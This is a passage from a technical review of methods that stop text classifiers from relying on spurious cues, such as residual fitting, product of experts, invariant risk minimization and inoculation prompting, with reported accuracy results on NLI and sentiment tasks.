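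Suppose there are two labels and the main classifier doesn't yet favour either. If the biased classifier gives the correct label a probability of 99%, so does the combined prediction. The remaining error is 0.01, compared with 0.5 in ordinary training. On a counterexample where the biased classifier gives the correct label only 1%, the remaining error is 0.99. With 990 examples that fit the cue and 10 counterexamples, each group contributes a total error of 9.9. The two groups therefore have equal influence, and the main classifier gains nothing by learning the cue.

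The total error at the start of training is then 19.8, about 4% of the 500 in ordinary training, which leaves a much weaker signal to learn from. Qiu and colleagues' formula gives the same 4% for a network that has already learned a 99% reliable cue. In practice, He and colleagues found that residual fitting converged slowly, so they trained BERT for eight epochs instead of four.

In the SNLI sweep, residual fitting made accuracy fall much less as the cheating rate rose. With a biased classifier that saw only the hypothesis, including the inserted label name, accuracy fell by at most about 5%, compared with about 20% for ordinary training at a cheating rate of 0.9. When the cue was weak, however, residual fitting was less accurate than ordinary training. A hypothesis also contains real evidence about the label, and the main classifier learns less from examples where the biased classifier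 has already used that evidence.

At a rate of 1, the biased classifier can predict every training example perfectly. This leaves no error for the main classifier to learn from, so it performs at chance on the test. He and colleagues conclude that such a dataset needs new or modified examples.

Reducing the weight of easy examples also works better than deleting them. On MNLI, He and colleagues built a biased classifier from word overlap and similar features. Residual fitting, which used this classifier to reduce the weight of easy examples, lowered BERT's ordinary accuracy from 84.5% to 81.7%. Deleting every example that the biased classifier got right lowered it to 51.7%. On HANS pairs with high word overlap, BERT trained on the remaining examples labeled almost everything non-entailment, apparently because it had learned the reverse of the original shortcut.

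Sanh and colleagues wanted a method that works when the cue is unknown. They used TinyBERT as the biased model and trained it on the full input, expecting such a small network to learn mostly shortcuts. They combined it with the main model in a product of experts, which multiplies the two models' probabilities for each label and rescales the results to sum to 1. This is equivalent to adding the models' scores, so the main model trains as in residual fitting.

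TinyBERT learned known cues. Sanh and colleagues examined 1,000 MNLI training examples that TinyBERT got wrong with high confidence. About 43% had a negated hypothesis, and TinyBERT tended to label these as contradictions. Another 43% had high word overlap between the premise and hypothesis, and it tended to label these as entailments.

In Sanh and colleagues' sweep, the product of experts made BERT-base's accuracy fall more slowly once the cheating rate reached about 0.6. Accuracy still dropped as the rate approached 1, because few training examples remained on which the cue was wrong, which they call a "few-shot regime". At a rate of 0.99, for example, their 20,000 training examples would include 200 counterexamples.

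The method has drawbacks on natural data too. On HANS, it raised BERT-base's accuracy on non-entailments from 26.7 to 56.4% but lowered it on entailments from 98.1 to 81.1%. Average accuracy over the two halves rose by only about 6 points, so some of the improvement on non-entailments came from predicting entailment less often. Accuracy on MNLI fell from 84.5 to 81.4%.

### Training sets in which the cue varies

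Invariant risk minimization divides the training data into groups called environments, such as reviews from different websites, and looks for a classifier that works equally well in all of them. A classifier relying on a cue that is right 70% of the time in one environment and 90% in another does not meet this requirement.

In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, Grunenwald and colleagues use a common approximation of the method. For each environment, it measures how the loss would change if all the classifier's scores were multiplied by a number slightly above or below 1:

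total loss = sum over environments of [loss + λ × (rate of change of the loss)²]

Here λ sets the strength of the penalty. A classifier that weights the cue by its average reliability of 80% is overconfident in the first environment and underconfident in the second. Smaller scores would lower the loss in the first and larger scores in the second, so both environments add to the penalty. A classifier that relies on evidence that is equally reliable in both environments can avoid the penalty in both.

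Grunenwald and colleagues applied the method to the actor-name cue. They inserted an actor's name into 5% of the film reviews, using Morgan Freeman for positive reviews and Adam Sandler for negative ones. The name matched the label every time in one environment and 85% of the time in the other. They reported accuracy for three versions of the test reviews.

| Test reviews | Ordinary training | Invariant training, λ = 100 |
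|---|---|---|
| Name agrees with the label | 87.0 | 72.6 |
| Original text | 75.9 | 71.6 |
| Name conflicts with the label | 57.4 | 67.1 |

This remedy shrinks the robustness gap from 11.1 points to 1.0 because shortcut-aligned accuracy falls by 14.4 points, while shortcut-free accuracy falls by only 4.3. Accuracy improves only on the conflicting test, where it rises by nearly 10 points, so the gap alone would be a misleading measure of the remedy's benefit.

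The effect also differed between the two sentiments, which the averages don't show. With λ = 100, conflicting names lowered accuracy on negative reviews by 14.8 points but raised it on positive ones by 5.1. The penalty therefore partly reversed the cue's effect instead of removing it. Weaker penalties avoided the reversal but left the model more reliant on the names.

With ordinary training, conflicting names lowered accuracy by 18.6 points when 5% of the reviews had a name, 16.0 points at 10% and 29.1 points at 25%, so the harm did not rise steadily with prevalence. At 25%, invariant training with λ = 50 reduced the drop to 11.5 points and slightly raised average accuracy across the three tests.

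In experiments with other inserted or selected cues, invariant training raised accuracy by 7 to 58 points on conflicting tests but lowered it by 2 to 12 points on data like the training data. The evidence is less consistent for cues that share a hidden cause with the label. The main results show gains for these cues on all three datasets, but ordinary training was more accurate in all 12 comparisons in the appendix.

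The method depends on differences between the environments, so it reduces to ordinary training if the cue is equally reliable in both. The experiments trained only a linear output layer on top of a frozen DistilBERT, a small version of BERT. Full fine-tuning might produce different results, because a network that can memorize its training data may satisfy the penalty while still relying on the cue.

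### Asking for the shortcut during training

Inoculation prompting can work even when no training example contradicts the cue. During fine-tuning, the researcher adds an instruction that asks the model to use the shortcut, then removes the instruction at test time. The Qwen3-1.7B experiments used the opposite approach, naming the intended feature in the prompt.

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct to rate the sentiment of restaurant reviews from 0 to 4. In the training data, reviews that mentioned ambiance always had a rating of 3 or 4, and the rest had a rating of 0 to 2. Each prompt listed the review's topics, which made the cue easier to learn. The added instruction could simply state that reviews in the ambiance category have higher sentiment than others.

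Averaged over at least 10 runs, the best instruction recovered most of the accuracy lost to the cue on a test set with the correlation reversed. Instructions that named a different topic, such as food or shoe size, did much worse, so the prompt has to describe the actual cue. More specific descriptions worked better.

A plausible explanation is similar to residual fitting. If the instruction already leads the model to give higher ratings to reviews that mention ambiance, then building the cue into the model's default behaviour during fine-tuning reduces the error less. Consistent with this, the more strongly an instruction made the model use the cue before fine-tuning, the better it tended to work as a remedy (correlation 0.90).

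The remedy doesn't erase the cue, since the inoculated model relied on ambiance more than a model trained without the instruction when the test prompt asked it to. The experiment also used Llama 3 8B Instruct, which could follow instructions before fine-tuning, unlike a plain BERT classifier. Wichers and colleagues did not vary the cue's prevalence in this experiment, so it does not show how the benefit changes when prevalence is below 100%.

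### Exceptions in the data or knowledge of the cue

These remedies suggest that training can reduce a classifier's reliance on a shortcut only if something distinguishes the shortcut from the task. Just Train Twice and the product of experts need training examples in which the shortcut does not predict the label. Residual fitting also requires a guess about which part of the input contains the cue. Invariant training needs environments in which the cue's reliability differs, so at least one of them must contain counterexamples. Inoculation prompting works without counterexamples, but only because a person describes the cue.

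The CDRE penalty also requires outside knowledge. It needs no cue labels for the main training set, but someone has to identify the cue, build a balanced pool of texts, and label the cue in them. Simply adding those texts to the training data might help just as much. At 99% prevalence, 100 texts in which cue and label are unrelated would double the number of exceptions in a training set of 10,000. Singh did not test this simpler remedy.

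A possible exception is GRASP, a method from *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026). It identifies the spurious factor without labels and changes the training updates so that fine-tuning does not increase the model's reliance on it. The paper proves that identification becomes more accurate as the spurious correlation gets stronger and the task more complex. If this holds for language classifiers, GRASP could work best at prevalences close to 100%, where error-based methods run out of examples. GRASP does not require knowledge of the particular cue, but its guarantee still depends on a more general assumption about how the task differs from the cue.
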